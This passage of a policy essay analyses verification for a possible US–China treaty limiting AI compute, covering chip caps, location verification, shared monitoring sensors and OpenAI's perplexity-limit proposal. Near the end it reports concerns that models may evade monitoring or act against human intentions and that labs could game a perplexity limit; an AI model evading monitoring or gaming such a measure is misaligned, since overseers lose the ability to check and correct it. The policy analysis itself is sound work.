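The controls help slightly with finding secret clusters. Older and Chinese-made chips use more electricity than Nvidia's latest for the same work, so a cluster built from them would be easier to notice. But the controls have also given Chinese buyers years of practice with shell companies and false paperwork, which would help anyone building a secret cluster.

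Better algorithms make every threshold less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could get the results of a 10²⁶ FLOP run with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need 11 days instead of 290. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well. The draft restricts research, with interviews and auditors to enforce the restrictions, though Scher and colleagues admit that they don't like this approach.

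### An equal cap, a proportional cap or a freeze

A cap on total compute doesn't require inspectors to distinguish training from other uses, but the two governments would have to agree on how much compute each could have. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States holds 20 million H100-equivalents and China 2.5 million. The actual American lead is probably roughly this large.

| Type of cap | US allowance | Chinese allowance | Effect |
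|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 million | 10 million | The US switches off half its chips and China can quadruple its stock |
| Two to one | 20 million | 10 million | The US stops growing and China can quadruple its stock |
| Freeze | 20 million | 2.5 million | Neither country can grow |

The equal cap favours China most, and the freeze favours the United States. The two-to-one cap would formally put China in second place, and the Chinese analysts who complain about "lasting institutional barriers" would probably attack it. But it would let China reduce the American advantage from 8:1 to 2:1, while American companies could only replace their old chips. Japan had less to gain from the ratio it accepted in 1922, because its navy was already much closer in size to the American one.

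If China added 1 million H100-equivalents a year, it would take seven and a half years to go from 2.5 million to 10 million. If the United States also sold it 2 million a year, it would take two and a half years. Washington could therefore offer a generous ceiling and use the export controls to keep China well below it. Chinese negotiators would surely notice this, and would have good reason to insist that the agreement include a schedule of chip deliveries.

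The type of cap also affects how each side would cheat. Under the equal cap, the United States would have a reason to hide chips to keep them running. A freeze would give both countries a reason to overstate how many chips they have, because the amount they declare at the start becomes their ceiling. China might then want to declare its smuggled chips if the United States offered an amnesty. Inspectors would have to check that declared chips exist as well as search for undeclared ones.

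Hidden chips would also matter more under a freeze. If China kept 500,000 chips off the register, it would be 20% over its frozen allowance, but only 5% over an allowance of 10 million.

### Location verification and the Nvidia summons

A 2025 dispute over a simple monitoring technology shows how little the United States and China trust each other's hardware. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the legislation would have required advanced AI chips to have location verification before companies could export them. Exporters would also have had to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

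Location verification can work by timing messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 8 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 800 kilometres of cable away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If smugglers had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, since the network may be busy, but a chip that never replies quickly warrants an inspection in person.

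This would help verify a compute agreement, because inspectors could confirm the rough location of many chips without visiting them all. It wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, saw the idea of tracking exported chips as a threat. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales to China, the regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. It noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they shouldn't have kill switches either.

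The regulator published no technical evidence against the H20, and a security scare suited Beijing's policy of promoting domestic chips. Chinese officials have since allowed some H200 imports, which suggests that their fear of American hardware is limited.

Still, the concern has some basis, because a bill in Congress would have required American chips to report their location to help enforce US restrictions. Chinese officials would see the same technology differently in a treaty that gave China something in return, but they first encountered it as a way to tighten the controls. This supports a narrow form of the foreclosure claim, that the controls have made a useful verification method politically harder to accept.

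Remote shutdown would be even more contentious. The draft treaty lists it among the methods inspectors could use, and would let the US–China council disable chips if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. China could veto such a decision under the treaty, but if an American company had designed the switch, Beijing would have to trust that nobody in Washington could operate it without the council's approval. Baker and colleagues advise caution about monitoring tools that can also be used to punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

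### Monitoring hardware that both sides can trust

China seems unlikely to accept secret monitoring features in Nvidia's chips while the United States restricts sales of those chips. The United States would be just as reluctant to rely on reports from Huawei-designed chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of building verification into chips.

External devices avoid some of this problem. One type would intercept data passing between chips and check whether it matched the work the operator had declared. Another would measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Both governments could examine the devices before installation, and engineers could attach them to American, Chinese or smuggled chips without relying on the chips' makers. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, though the strongest would need redesigned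 hardware around the chips.

The two countries could also take turns building and inspecting the equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. For data centres, China might build power sensors to a shared design and let American inspectors take some apart.

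Suppose China built 1,000 sensors and the inspectors chose 50 at random to dismantle. If 100 of the sensors were rigged, the chance of missing them all would be less than 1%. If only ten were rigged, it would be about 60%. Random checks would therefore make widespread cheating risky, but inspectors would need other evidence to detect a few rigged sensors at the most important site.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in joint development could plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure, but they still consider verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, while the Western technology embargo was still in force. In the early 1960s, Washington shared the basic design of a lock for nuclear weapons with Moscow, because the design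 was simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

Power sensors probably raise fewer export-control concerns than advanced chips do. If American and Chinese engineers started with sensors and tamper-proof seals, they might need few exceptions to the export rules. Work on the security of the chips themselves would be much harder to license.

### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

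In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested a measure of AI progress that doesn't depend on chips. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

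To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N]

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4. If that probability rises to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2. The quantity inside the square brackets is the pretraining loss, which measures the same thing on a different scale.

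A limit on perplexity has an important advantage over a limit on FLOP, because it also accounts for better algorithms. If a company found a way to train the same model with a third of the computation, the model would be just as close to the perplexity limit as before. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

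It would also suit a US–China agreement in some ways. A Chinese company could report its model's score without revealing how many chips it owned or where it got them. Like a training-run limit, it would be the same for both countries and would restrict the leading American companies first.

Comparing scores between countries would be difficult, however. thezvi points out that scores depend on how each developer divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "semiconductor" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1 in 4. The whole word still has a probability of 1 in 16, but the second model's perplexity is only 4. Testers could correct for this by measuring the score per character, but they would still have to agree on a mix of English, Chinese and computer code, and keep the test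 secret from every developer.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea but didn't think perplexity was enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that perplexity doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

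Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its score without making it less useful. If a limit covered only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites Anthropic's reply that labs could use a pause to look for better training methods. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

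These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but a FLOP limit that covered only the first stage of training would also miss the effects of later stages. The draft treaty avoids this problem by including reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run.

OpenAI's proposal is also far from a treaty. It doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Inspectors can only test the models they know about. A company could submit a weak model for testing and train a stronger one on uncounted chips, so the two governments would still have to look for hidden data centres.
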